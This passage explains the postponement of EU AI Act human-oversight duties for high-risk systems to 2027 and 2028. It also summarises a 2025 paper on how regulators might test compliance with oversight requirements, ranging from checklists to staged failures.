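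None of this is binding yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent probably won't count as high-risk even then.

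Regulators will also have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and someone assigned to press it, but a regulator would have to stage failures to find out whether that person would press it in time.
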